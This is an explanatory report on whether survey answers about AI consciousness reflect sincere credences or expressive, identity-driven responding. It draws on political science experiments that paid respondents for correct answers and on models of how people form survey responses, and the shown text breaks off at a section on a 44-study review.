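# Sincere Belief and Expressive Answers in Surveys about AI Consciousness

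## What a survey answer about AI consciousness can mean

For several years, researchers have asked members of the public and people who work on AI how likely it is that an AI system is conscious or one day will be. The answers are usually percentages, which may not match what respondents believe. Researchers who run political surveys have learned to be careful about this because some people answer factual questions in the way that suits their party. Small payments for correct answers shrink the gap between the parties. Answers about AI consciousness are even harder to interpret because nobody can look up the correct one.

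Take one respondent. When she thinks it over alone, she gives a 10% chance that at least one AI system in use today is conscious. Her friends and colleagues scoff at the idea, and in company so does she. A survey question on the subject reaches her, and she writes 0%. (The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, announcing his book *AI and Consciousness: A Skeptical Overview* (2026), set himself apart both from "boosters", who expect conscious AI soon, and from "scoffers". Her circle are scoffers. A respondent among boosters might just as well turn a private 10% into 40%.)

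In this report, a system is conscious if it has subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. Sentience is narrower, the capacity for good or bad experiences such as pleasure and pain. A creature that saw colours but never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious without being sentient. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults, conducted in May 2024. The survey used "subjective experience" as an umbrella term for both consciousness and sentience, and explained it as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", with perceiving and feeling as examples.

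A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. The respondent's credence that some current AI is conscious is 0.10, but her stated credence, the one she reports to the researcher, is 0. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz 2019) defines a belief as a probability distribution over a set of statements of which exactly one is true, and counts a person as believing a statement when she gives it a probability above one half. By that standard the respondent believes that no current AI is conscious, and she could honestly answer "no" to a yes-or-no question. Writing 0% conveys the same belief but leaves out her doubt. Taken literally, it is also an extreme position, because under the ordinary rules of probability no later evidence can raise a credence of exactly 0. Few people who write 0% can mean that. Some are sincerely rounding, since someone whose credence is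 0.3% will write 0 on a scale of whole percentages.

Expressive responding means giving survey answers that favour one's side more than one's underlying perceptions do. The respondent's 0% fits this definition, whether or not she knew when she answered that it differed from her own perception.

### Five routes to the same number

A researcher who finds 0% in a column of data cannot see how the respondent got there. There are at least five possibilities.

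- A settled belief: the respondent formed a credence before the survey and reports it. A biologist decided years ago that only living things can have experiences, and she would write 0% again next month.
- A guess made up on the spot: the respondent had no credence until the question came, and produces one from whatever occurs to him. A retired bus driver who has never wondered about the matter remembers a chatbot that kept getting his address wrong, and writes 0%.
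- A knowing misreport: the respondent holds one credence and deliberately writes another. The 10% respondent does this if she thinks "ten" and writes "zero" because zero is what people like her say.
- Identity-driven reasoning that the respondent believes: attachment to a group steers his thinking, and he accepts where it leads. A colleague of hers has the same stock of doubts, but on reading the question he recalls only the arguments his circle likes to repeat, and 0% strikes him as the plain result of thinking it through.
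- A different understanding of the word "conscious": the respondent answers sincerely about something other than what the researcher meant. A nurse takes the word as she uses it of patients, awake and responsive in a living body, and writes 0%, though she would have given 10% for subjective experience.

In research on politics, misreporting is also called partisan cheerleading, and sincere reasoning driven by identity is usually called congenial inference. Bullock and Lenz trace both to what psychologists call directional motives, desires to give a particular answer whether or not it is correct. These compete with an accuracy motive. People who are sure of the facts can satisfy a directional motive only by giving an answer they think is false. If they are unsure, the motive can also bias their search through memory or lead them to use a rule of thumb, such as "whatever makes the hype look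 silly is probably right".

Bullock and Lenz also describe a kind of sincere guess that is easy to mistake for group loyalty. A person with almost no idea of the answer may use the group's view as the best clue available. Asked how inflation changed under President Reagan, a Republican may know only that Reagan was a Republican, think that Republicans generally govern well, and guess that inflation fell. Similarly, a respondent whose colleagues all know more about computers than he does, and all scoff at the idea of AI consciousness, might answer 0% only because he wants to be right. A survey could then show a wide gap between groups even if no one answered out of loyalty.

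People can misreport without feeling that they are lying. *How We Do Things with Surveys* (2025) treats survey answers as speech acts, which can do more than describe the world. In its example, a citizen is so eager to vote that he has a car accident on the way to the polls, and he later reports having voted. His answer is false, but it conveys his sense of civic duty fairly accurately. Respondents can also use an answer for identity signalling, to show others or themselves which group they belong to. The 10% respondent may want to show that she isn't fooled by talking software. It is uncertain how strong this wish can be in an anonymous survey, since her friends will never see her answer and she can signal only to the researcher, to readers of the published totals, and to herself.

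People probably often differ in how they understand questions about AI consciousness. Live Science, in *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, reported on a study whose design showed that non-experts do not understand phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, as a neuroscientist or psychologist would. A definition at the top of the questionnaire helps respondents who read it and keep it in mind. But people can interpret even familiar words inconsistently. Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, interviewed people twice about government services, jobs and aid to black Americans, and argued that the same person often understands the same question so differently each time that they are in effect answering two questions.

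### How people put an answer together

Survey research suggests that guesses made up on the spot are closer to the norm than to the exception, though they may seem to come only from the odd respondent who should have ticked "don't know".

Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski (2000), in *The psychology of survey response*, proposed a theory of how people answer different types of question. The European Survey Research Association's *Cognition in Surveys 2* lists the four stages of their model: understanding the question, retrieving information from memory, deriving a judgement, and formulating a response. People can answer a question about their age almost entirely from memory. But most people have no stored estimate of the probability that a machine has experiences, so they have to form a judgement when asked.

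In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) condensed the idea into three axioms. The first is that most people have reasons to favour each side of most issues, which they call considerations. The second is that people answer by averaging over the considerations that are salient at that moment. The third is that salience depends partly on chance, but considerations the person has thought about recently are more likely to be salient.

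Suppose a respondent has ten considerations about whether a current AI system might be conscious, three in favour and seven against, and recalls three of them as she reads the question. If she is equally likely to recall each one, the chance that all three point against consciousness is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8, or about 29%. On those occasions she can sincerely answer 0%, and on the others she gives a higher number. Zaller and Feldman expect people who rarely think about an issue to have perhaps one consideration within reach, which would raise the chance of a sincere 0% to 70%. Congenial inference is consistent with this model, because attachment to a group makes some considerations easier to recall than others.

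Much of the evidence concerns how unstable survey answers are. In 1980 the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asked the same people the same questions about Russia and government services in January and June. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Question order also affects answers. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of respondents were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States, compared with 73% of those who were first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters.

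To observe these considerations directly, Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 study in which interviewers asked people what was going through their minds. In May, one teacher emphatically favoured more government spending because the schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. When interviewers made people stop and think before answering, roughly 75% showed some sign of conflict. The thoughts people described just after answering correlated with their answers at about 0.70, which is high, but some of those thoughts may be justifications for an answer already given. For thoughts described beforehand, the correlation was about 0.40. Zaller and Feldman attribute the drop largely to errors in recording the answers, and they concede that the correlations alone do not prove that the thoughts produced the answers. Other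 scholars had instead explained the instability by arguing that people have stable attitudes but vague questions measure them badly.

The findings above concern policy preferences, but Graham (2022), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, gives some reason to think that probabilities about matters of fact behave similarly. He studied people who said they were 100% certain of falsehoods about climate change, vaccine side effects and the COVID-19 death toll. Even their answers were substantially unstable over time, and about as stable as those of people who were certain of a nonpolitical falsehood, that electrons are larger than atoms. Graham interprets such claims of certainty as "miseducated" guesses that rest on mistaken inference. An answer of 0% on AI consciousness is also a claim of certainty, and it may be no more stable. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*,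 suggests that attitudes on this topic may be particularly malleable, because many people may not yet have thought deeply about it.

If people form their answers when asked, the 10% respondent has no figure stored in memory, and her private credence is better understood as the figure she tends to reach when she considers the question quietly and nothing biases her thinking. Philosophers disagree about whether such private verdicts or a person's actions determine what she believes. Her 0% is a misreport only if she had reached something like 10% when she wrote it. If she thought of her friends first and never formed the 10%, the 0% was congenial inference.

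### Why the route matters

Researchers already use stated credences as evidence. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), a framework for measuring how well countries are prepared for the possibility of sentient AI, cites two surveys of this kind, including one in which 67 specialists gave a median probability of 20% that digital minds will be created by 2030. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness: Shifting Focus Towards Tractable Questions*, argues that decisions in this area will have to rest on unsettled, at best probabilistic, models that reflect human judgements and not an objective truth about AI. Caviola expects beliefs about AI sentience to influence regulation, consumer demand and decisions about rights for AI systems. A society could waste resources and resist useful safety measures if it sees sentience where there is none, or permit suffering on an enormous scale if it overlooks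 real sentience.

Dreksler and colleagues describe an argument that a realistic possibility of subjective experience is enough to justify precautions for an AI system's welfare. Someone who accepts it may act on a probability of 10% but will not act on 0%, although both numbers amount to "no". How much misreporting distorts the results depends on which summary statistic a reader uses. Imagine 100 respondents, 70 with a credence of 1% and 30 with a credence of 10%. The mean is 3.7%. If all 30 write 0% instead, the mean drops to 0.7%, while the median stays at 1%. The mean and median also differ widely in real data. The AI researchers in the 2024 survey gave a median of 1% and a mean of about 12% for the chance that an AI system with subjective experience already existed.

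An insincere answer misstates what the respondent believes, so it is a worse basis for predicting behaviour than a sincere but biased answer, which reports the belief accurately but is a poor guide to the AI. In *Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman describe a hopeful reading of political misreports, in which people who knowingly give a false answer can still act on what they know, but they judge the evidence for such insincerity on divisive matters to be limited. The respondent who believes 10% but answers 0% might vote for a cheap precaution in a secret ballot, while her colleague who has talked himself into 0% would not. At a public meeting the two might act alike, because the friends who made 0% attractive on the form might be sitting next to her.

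People who consult experts to learn about AI will find biased reasoning harder to correct than misreporting. An expert who misreports has a better private judgement than the one on the form, and a survey that made honesty easier or more rewarding could recover it. An expert whose loyalties have shaped their reasoning believes their answer, so if they put the chance that an AI is conscious at 0%, they will give the same number when asked to be honest.

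## Deliberate misreporting and the experiments that pay for correct answers

Political scientists have tried to encourage honest answers by paying for correct ones, using questions whose answers they could check. In 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency, the American National Election Studies asked whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980. It had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) reports that over 80% of strong Republicans said it had got better, compared with about 30% of strong Democrats. Most of the other strong Democrats may have had the facts wrong, but some may have suspected that unemployment had fallen and been unwilling to give Reagan the credit. Paying them for the right answer might change what they say.

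### When cheering beats honesty

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, turned this idea into a model. Suppose a Democrat has to say whether unemployment "rose" or "fell" under Reagan. She likes to give true answers, she likes money, and she likes to make her party look good. Let p be the probability she assigns to an answer being right, I the payment for a right answer, and c her taste for cheering. Let e be 1 for the answer that favours her party and 0 for the other one. Her expected utility from an answer is

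EU = (1 + I)p + c·e

The 1 in the brackets represents the value of honesty. Bullock and colleagues assume that the honesty value of an answer equals the probability that it is true, so a payment adds to the reward the respondent already gets from honesty. Because c is measured in the same unit, a c of 0.5 means that cheering is worth half as much to her as giving an answer she is certain is true.

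Now let p refer only to the party answer, "rose". That answer gives her (1 + I)p + c. The other answer, "fell", is right with probability 1 − p and offers no chance to cheer, so it gives her (1 + I)(1 − p). She chooses "rose" when the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p)

Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that unemployment rose, and her taste for cheering is 0.5. Without payment the threshold is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Her taste for cheering is above it, so she says "rose" although she thinks "fell" is more likely. With a payment of I = 0.5, the threshold goes up to 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and she answers honestly. The utilities are:

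| Answer | No payment | Payment of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Rose" (favours her party) | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.80 | 1.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.95 |
| "Fell" | 0.70 | 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 |

Her Republican neighbour also believes there is a 70% chance that unemployment fell. He says "fell" with or without the money, because his honest answer is also the loyal one. An ordinary survey would record a disagreement between them, and a survey that pays for correct answers would not, although their beliefs are the same in both.

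Payment does not change everyone's answer. If p is above 0.5, the party answer is also the respondent's honest one, and money only gives her another reason to choose it. If c is 2, a payment of 0.5 is far too small to change her answer. Uncertainty also weakens the effect, because a payment raises the threshold by I(1 − 2p). With I = 0.5, the threshold rises by 0.4 when p is 0.1, but by only 0.05 when p is 0.45. At p = 0.5, it stays at zero whatever the payment. A Democrat who has no idea what happened to unemployment expects to earn the same from either answer, so even a thousand-dollar prize gives her no reason to abandon the party answer.

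A gap that remains after payment could therefore come from real disagreement, a strong taste for cheering, or ignorance. To get people who didn't know the answer to say so, Bullock and colleagues also paid for "don't know". In their model, this answer is worth a fixed amount for admitting ignorance plus the researcher's payment. In their example, these are 0.5 and 0.75, for a total of 1.25, and the payment for a correct answer is 1. A Democrat with p = 0.5 and c = 0.2 would get 2 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2 from the party answer and 1.0 from the other, so she chooses "don't know". If her c were 0.5, she would get 1.5 from the party answer and would still give it.

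Whether an ignorant cheerleader is misreporting depends on how strictly we define the term. At p = 0.5 she believes neither answer, so she is saying something she doesn't believe. But she isn't hiding a better answer, and payment can at most get her to admit that she doesn't know.

When the model is applied to a yes-or-no question about AI consciousness, the respondent with a private credence of 10% can honestly answer "no", as her scoffing friends would, so her honesty and loyalty don't conflict. If her friends were boosters, she would say "yes" only if c were at least 0.8. The model covers only a choice between fixed answers. Paying people for honest probabilities requires a different kind of formula, called a scoring rule.

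### Seventeen cents an answer

Bullock and colleagues ran their first experiment in October 2008, in an internet survey by the polling firm YouGov/Polimetrix. The sample approximated the US adult population. They randomly assigned 312 people to a control group and 314 to a paid group, and analysed the answers of the 419 who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Everyone had 20 seconds for each of twelve questions, with no "don't know" option. For every correct answer, people in the paid group got an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate.

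Ten of the questions had some connection to party politics, such as whether American deaths in Iraq had gone up or down, how inflation had changed under President George W. Bush, and how old John McCain was. The other two, on the price of gold on 18 January 1980 and the year Bangladesh became independent, were included to catch people who looked up the answers. The paid group did no better on these two than the control group, so there was little sign of cheating.

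The researchers placed every answer on a scale from 0, the most Republican, to 1, the most Democratic. In the control group, eight of the ten political questions showed a gap in the expected direction that passed a fairly lenient statistical test. These gaps ranged from 0.04 for McCain's age to 0.24 for deaths in Iraq. Their average was 0.118 in the control group and 0.053 in the paid group, which is 55% smaller.

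People had about a 1 in 100 chance of winning the $200. If a perfect score doubled that chance, twelve correct answers added $2 to their expected winnings, or about 17 cents each. Bullock and colleagues conclude that more than half of the gap may have come from people who valued cheering at less than 17 cents.

The size of the fall varied a lot between questions. The gap in estimates of Bush's approval rating disappeared, while the gap on inflation only fell from about 0.20 to 0.175. Only the change for Bush's approval rating was statistically significant individually. Choosing the eight questions by the size of their gaps in the control group may have somewhat exaggerated the average fall, because some of those gaps will have been large by chance.

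Payment also weakened the link between what people said about the facts and how they planned to vote. In the control group, people whose answers were one standard deviation more Democratic were 22 percentage points more likely to plan to vote for Barack Obama. In the paid group, the difference was only 13 points. A researcher who took the unpaid answers at face value would overestimate how closely people's factual beliefs are tied to their votes.

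### Paying people to admit ignorance

The second experiment, in 2012, used workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Bullock and colleagues assigned 156 people to a control group, 534 to a group that earned money for correct answers, and 660 to a group that could also earn money by choosing "don't know". They analysed the 795 who identified with one of the two parties.

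People answered by moving an arrow along a line. For the change in unemployment under Bush, for example, the line ran from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 4. A bar under the arrow covered a fifth of the line, and an answer counted as correct if the true value fell within the bar. Everyone answered five questions before learning which group they were in, then answered seven more, including the first five again. The control group got a flat bonus of 50 cents. The others earned a random amount between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. The third group could instead answer "don't know" and receive 20%, 25% or 33% of that amount.

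On the ten questions that had shown partisan gaps before the payments began, the average gap was 14.5% of the scale in the control group, 5.8% in the group paid for correct answers (60% smaller), and 2.8% in the group also paid for "don't know" (about 80% smaller). On the question about unemployment under Bush, gaps of these sizes would put Democrats and Republicans about 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points apart.

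The size of the payment seems to have mattered less than whether one was offered. Ten cents reduced the gap by 56% and a dollar reduced it by 80%, but 75 cents reduced it less than ten cents did, and the difference between the lowest and highest payments was only marginally significant.

About 48% of answers in the third group were "don't know", which is surprisingly high because a person who placed the bar at random had about a 20% chance of covering the right answer. When "don't know" paid 20% of the full amount, anyone who could rule out even part of the line would expect to earn more by guessing, yet 46% of answers were still "don't know". Bullock and colleagues conclude that many people are aware that they don't know the answer. Some may also have preferred a guaranteed payment to a gamble, or found it easier to tick a box.

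The 80% figure depends on how Bullock and colleagues scored "don't know" answers. They placed every one at the same point on the scale for both parties, so each automatically narrowed the gap. They reason that someone who chooses "don't know" has given up a chance to cheer for their party. But the figure cannot show that Democrats and Republicans agreed about the facts, since about half of the answers contained no claim about the facts. On questions where people later took the money for "don't know", their earlier answers had been just as partisan as everyone else's, even though they knew very little.

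The journal version, *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015), moved the model to an appendix but left the main results almost unchanged. Bullock and Lenz report that the partisan gap fell from 12% to 5% in the first experiment, a 56% reduction, and from 15% to 6% in the second, a 60% reduction. When "don't know" answers were also paid, the reduction was again 80%, and with the largest payments of both kinds the gap vanished. They put the share of "don't know" answers at 46%, slightly below the working paper's overall figure. When people could choose "don't know" but earned nothing for it, the share was only 15%.

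According to an appendix to the working paper, the average answer was 0.28 of the scale away from the truth in both the control group and the group paid for correct answers. Payment had moved Democrats and Republicans towards each other, but no closer to the facts. If cheerleaders had known the right answers and concealed them, payment should have made their answers more accurate, so this result makes it harder to explain the whole change as people revealing hidden knowledge. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the two parties either shared the same mistaken beliefs or had such weak beliefs that people were more or less guessing. Either way, payment seems mostly to have removed a partisan slant from answers to questions that people knew little about.

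### A polite request instead of money

Prior, Sood and Khanna ran two experiments on nationally representative internet surveys, one in October 2004 with 618 completed interviews and one in the spring of 2008 with 1,511. In each, they asked five questions about the economy, including the unemployment rate, the size of the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. Some questions were hard; for example, fewer than 3% of respondents came within one percentage point of the poverty rate.

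In 2004, a randomly chosen group earned $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, a third of respondents earned $2 for each correct answer, and another third read an appeal that offered no money. The appeal said that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was important to the research, and it promised to show respondents their number of correct answers at the end. The remaining third answered as they would in an ordinary survey. To discourage people from looking up answers, the researchers limited each question to 60 seconds in 2004 and at most 90 seconds in 2008.

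Prior and colleagues measured bias by the direction of people's mistakes. In 2004 Republicans held the White House and Congress, so underestimating unemployment was a congenial error for a Republican, meaning one that flattered his party, and an uncongenial error for a Democrat. Bullock and Lenz report that congenial errors were 12 percentage points more common than uncongenial ones in the control groups, and that payment cut the difference to 6 points. The appeal reduced the difference about as much as the $2 payment did.

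That result is encouraging for researchers studying AI consciousness, because a request for accuracy requires no payment and they don't need to know the answer to make it. But this appeal came with a promise to mark the answers, which researchers could not keep in a survey about AI consciousness. The appeal may also have worked unusually well, since Bullock and colleagues found no clear effect when they tried a brief request of their own.

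*You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna 2013), an earlier working paper, gives more detail on the 2008 survey. For a random half of respondents, the questions mentioned President Bush. The researchers compared how likely Democrats and Republicans were to make the economy sound worse than it was. When the questions didn't mention Bush, the money and the appeal together reduced the gap between the parties from 16 percentage points to 5. When the questions named him, the gap started at 22 points and fell only to 16. Naming Bush therefore widened the partisan gap and made the incentives less effective. Naming a famous technology executive in questions about AI consciousness could plausibly have a similar effect.

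Those figures cover only some of the survey's respondents. By 2008 many Republicans had turned against Bush, and it was unclear which answer their loyalties would favour. The researchers therefore left out independents, the 40% of Republicans who disapproved of Bush's handling of the economy, and the few Democrats who approved of it. Because the remaining respondents had clear loyalties, the gaps between them are probably larger than the gaps between all Democrats and all Republicans.

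The working paper also used 13 unrelated questions to compare people by their general political knowledge. In the control group, the gap between partisans' answers was wider among more knowledgeable people. With an incentive to be accurate, the gap was modest and about the same at every level of knowledge. This is roughly what one would expect if some well-informed people knew more than their answers suggested. But the evidence on accuracy is again mixed, since according to Bullock and Lenz, incentives made answers more accurate in the first study but not in the second.

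Prior and colleagues do not claim that all the bias was deliberate. Offering two dollars for a correct answer might also lead a Democrat to reconsider an inference that suits her politics, and payment experiments cannot distinguish her from someone who knows the unemployment rate and deliberately gives a higher one.

### Photographs and voting records

Researchers who want to catch deliberate misreports need a question that respondents can hardly get wrong by honest reasoning. President Trump's inauguration in January 2017 provided one. His press secretary claimed that it had drawn the largest audience ever to witness an inauguration, although photographs plainly showed a smaller crowd than at Barack Obama's. Within days, Schaffner and Luks (2017) surveyed 1,388 American adults for *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, and showed all of them a photograph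 of each crowd.

Half of the respondents had to match each photograph to its inauguration. Among Trump voters, 41% answered wrongly, compared with 8% of Clinton voters and 21% of nonvoters. Many of these wrong answers could have been sincere, because someone who had never seen the photographs might well guess that the president they liked had drawn the bigger crowd.

The other half of respondents only had to say which photograph had more people in it. Among Trump voters, 15% chose the wrong photograph, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of nonvoters. This difference is hard to explain without misreporting. Bullock and Lenz point out that people don't need to search their memories for reasons when the answer is in front of them, so biased reasoning should have little effect. The 3% among nonvoters suggests how often people get such a question wrong through haste or carelessness. Subtracting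 it leaves about 12% of Trump voters who probably knew which crowd was larger but chose the other one.

Even this question is slightly ambiguous, because a Trump voter who thought the press had picked a misleading photograph might have answered about the event rather than the picture. The 12% could also understate how willing people were to misreport, because respondents who had not heard about the controversy had no reason to give a false answer.

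Ross and Levy (2023) repeated the experiment from Schaffner and Luks's *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018), using the same dispute about crowds. According to PsyPost's *Expressive responding* (2024), more Republicans than Democrats again chose the wrong photograph, but the effect was smaller. Perhaps choosing it had become a less useful way to show support once the dispute was old. The method works only when an answer is so obviously false that almost nobody could believe it.

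Shino, Smith and Uribe (2022) asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted and compared their answers with official records. During the 2020 presidential campaign, Republican politicians attacked voting by mail, which until then had not been much of a party issue. A sizeable share of Republicans who usually voted by mail said they usually voted in person.

Some of these people may have misremembered and guessed, giving the answer they thought fit a good Republican. That is less likely for people who always vote by the same method, and the evidence of misreporting holds up among those who used one method in all four elections examined. The false answers are informative because they concern the respondents' own habits, which they knew better than any fact about the economy. A stated credence about AI consciousness is also a report about oneself, but there is no official record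 to check it against.

### Why misreport when nobody is watching

The respondents in these experiments had little chance to impress anyone. In the first experiment by Bullock and colleagues, people were told that the researchers would not share anyone's score. If people cheered anyway, they probably got some reward other than impressing others.

Graham and Huber (2022), in *The Expressive Value of Answering Survey Questions*, tested whether people find answering survey questions rewarding by letting participants in a survey experiment choose to answer additional ones. Someone who volunteers for more questions presumably gets something out of answering them. Graham and Huber found that most respondents get some expressive benefit, and that it is greatest for questions easily connected to party politics. Internal rewards seemed to matter more than a wish to be heard by others.

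This helps explain what the c in the model might consist of. A person can enjoy siding with her party in private, much as a football fan enjoys shouting at the television, and she may dislike ticking a box that gives the other side credit. So a respondent who thinks 10% might write 0%, even if no one will ever know, to avoid feeling that she has made a small concession to the people she and her friends laugh at.

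Whether the reward for misreporting is social or internal affects which remedies are likely to work. A promise of anonymity removes the fear of what others will think, but it doesn't remove an internal reward, because the respondent still knows what she wrote. Enough money can outweigh either reward, and the 17-cent calculation suggests that many people need only a little. But paying for correct answers requires someone to decide which ones are correct.

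Graham and Huber also found that people who volunteered for questions about politicised rumours gave more partisan answers than people who avoided them. A survey that advertises its subject could therefore attract the respondents who most enjoy taking a side. An invitation to "a survey about whether AI is conscious" might attract people with strong views on either side and lose people with no strong feelings, while an invitation to "a survey about technology" would reveal less about the subject.

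## Biased reasoning and the criticisms of the payment experiments

Paying survey respondents for correct answers narrows the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The money might lead people who were lying to answer honestly, but it might also lead people whose loyalties had biased their reasoning to think again.

Bullock and Lenz define congenial inference as either a biased search of memory or the use of a rule of thumb that favours one's party. Either way, the person believes the answer he reaches.

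Suppose a survey in 2024 asks a Republican whether unemployment has risen or fallen under President Biden. He has four relevant memories: his sister quickly found a new job, restaurants in his town are hiring, a nearby factory has closed, and his cousin has lost her overtime. He might think of his sister and the restaurants, conclude that unemployment has probably fallen, and misreport his belief by ticking "rose" because he refuses to give Biden credit. Or Biden's name might remind him of the factory and his cousin, and he ticks "rose" in good faith. The survey records the same answer in both cases, and that answer is more partisan than his memories, which are evenly balanced.

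Now the survey offers him a dollar for the correct answer. If he was misreporting, he ticks "fell" to get it. If his reasoning was biased, the dollar gives him a motive to think a little longer, and he remembers his sister and may tick "fell" as well. Bullock and Lenz call this "something like an empiricist's nightmare", because the two processes look the same in survey data and often respond to the same remedies.

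For some purposes, the difference between the two processes doesn't matter. Political scientists have long asked whether party loyalty filters what people notice about the world. Graham, who reanalysed data from dozens of earlier studies in a 2026 review of this research, points out that both processes make this filtering look stronger than it is. The man remembers his sister and the restaurants whichever process led him to answer "rose". But the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know how he will judge the government, because loyalty that biased his reasoning in the survey may well bias it again when he votes.

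### What the argument from payment assumes

It is tempting to conclude that if payment shrinks the gap, the unpaid answers must have been insincere. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Chance decides who gets the offer of money, so the payment must have caused the difference between the paid and unpaid groups.
2. Payment changes what people are willing to report, but not what they believe when they answer.
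3. The paid answers therefore show what people in both groups believed.
4. So the unpaid people who would have changed their answers for money believed one thing and wrote another.

Random assignment makes it fairly secure that payment caused the change in answers. The argument is weaker in assuming that payment doesn't also change what people believe. That assumption is false for a man who remembers his sister only when he is offered a dollar, because the payment changes what he considers when forming his belief. Even if the argument worked, it would apply only to the part of the gap that payment removed.

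Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn’t Cheap*, reason in much this way. They asked Americans on the survey platform Prolific to forecast inflation over the coming year, surveying about 1,000 people in September 2024 and about 1,000 in March 2025. Some were offered up to $10, payable a year later, if their forecast was accurate. In March 2025, two months after President Trump returned to office, Democrats without this incentive expected inflation of 14.9% on average, while Republicans expected prices to fall by 1.6%. With the incentive, the averages were 6.3% and −0.6%. On a measure that compares the full distributions of forecasts, the incentive narrowed the gap between the parties by about 70%. Rholes and Wabitsch conclude that most of the disagreement was cheap talk, meaning that people expressed their identity because they lost nothing by doing so.

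In their scheme, paying for accuracy removes cheap talk but not biased reasoning. But they also describe politically motivated reasoning as partly "incentive-elastic", meaning that money can reduce it, so some of what they count as cheap talk may have been biased reasoning. Extreme forecasts also account for much of the change in the partisan gap. In March 2025 the median inflation forecasts were 5.0% for Democrats and 1.8% for Republicans without the incentive, and 4.0% and 2.0% with it, so the gap between the medians fell by a little under 40%. Someone who predicts 50% inflation may be cheering for their party or answering carelessly, and payment discourages both.

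### Other things money can do

Bullock and Lenz consider the most serious objection to be that payment may make people think more carefully, as the man did when he remembered his sister. They offer no reply based on the payment experiments themselves, which they describe as in a sense too powerful. Separating misreporting from biased reasoning requires a different kind of experiment.

People might also look up the answers. Graham expects the usual precautions, such as time limits, to be only partly effective. He also notes that cheating moves both parties' averages towards the same true figure, so much of its effect cancels out when researchers subtract one from the other. Suppose unemployment is 5%, and Democrats guess 6% on average while Republicans guess 8%. If payment leads an extra tenth of each party to look up the figure, the averages become 5.9% and 7.7%, and the gap shrinks only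 from 2 points to 1.8. For cheating to remove a third of the gap, about a third of respondents would have to cheat.

Paying for predictions is a more thorough precaution, because nobody can look up a figure that doesn't exist yet. Allcott and colleagues did this in April 2020, when they asked Americans how many confirmed COVID-19 cases there would be that month. Democrats expected more cases than Republicans did, and according to Malka and Adelman, payment did not narrow the gap. But payment greatly narrowed the gap in predictions of how many people would approve of Trump's handling of the pandemic. So payment can have a large effect even when respondents can't look up the answer.

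In 2018 the political scientist Adam Berinsky raised a different worry, that people who want the money would give the answer they expect the researcher to mark as correct, even if they don't believe it. A Republican who thinks the government manipulates its unemployment figures might still enter the official rate because he assumes that professors trust it, so paying him would produce an insincere answer.

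Bullock and Lenz reply that if people were guessing what liberal professors think, payment should have its greatest effect on questions whose correct answers favour the Democrats. In the experiments by Bullock and colleagues, payment instead narrowed the partisan gap more when the correct answer favoured the Republicans (by 12 percentage points) than when it favoured the Democrats (by 7). However, this comparison rests on only seven questions, and it doesn't rule out the possibility that respondents expect researchers to use official figures, whichever party those figures favour. The comparison also can't be made with a single question, as in a follow-up by Bullock and colleagues about unemployment during President Obama's first term. Payment reduced the gap in that study from 36.6% of the scale to 23.4%, and Malka and Adelman think Berinsky's objection may explain part of the fall.

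Graham suggests telling respondents exactly which figure counts as correct, for example the official unemployment rate as the Bureau of Labor Statistics defines it. No such figure exists for AI consciousness, so if researchers offered money for the "correct" probability that a current system is conscious, respondents could earn it only by guessing what the researchers believed.

Berinsky's experiments rewarded people for giving a particular answer, whether or not it was true. Some respondents could finish a survey five minutes early if they rejected the rumour that Obama is a Muslim. Of the Republicans given this offer, 42% still endorsed the rumour, compared with 44% of Republicans who weren't. Either nearly all of those who endorsed it meant it, or five minutes was too small a reward. Bullock and Lenz used another experiment to calculate roughly that the five minutes were worth about $3,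 more than the payment experiments usually offered for an answer.

Payment can also discourage honest guesses. Someone whose only clue to the answer is his party may sincerely offer a hunch when he isn't paid, but drop it when he can earn 33 cents by admitting he doesn't know. The partisan gap then narrows even though nobody was insincere. Malka and Adelman find this problem in the second experiment by Bullock and colleagues, where the unpaid group had no "don't know" option and some paid respondents earned money for choosing it.

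The follow-up question about Obama had another flaw. The researchers counted "don't know" as a neutral answer for paid respondents but left it out of the analysis for unpaid ones. If, for example, 15% of the unpaid group chose "don't know", counting those answers as neutral would have lowered the starting gap from 36.6% to about 31%, and the payments would have looked less effective. This difference in scoring can't explain why the gap also narrowed among people who earned money only for correct answers. But they may have trusted their partisan hunches less once money was at stake, and chosen answers nearer the middle of the scale.

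### What 44 studies show together

The early payment experiments cut the partisan gap by about half or more. In 2019, Bullock and Lenz suggested that motivated answers, deliberate or not, might account for at least half of the gap on questions like these. Later experiments have made that estimate look too high.

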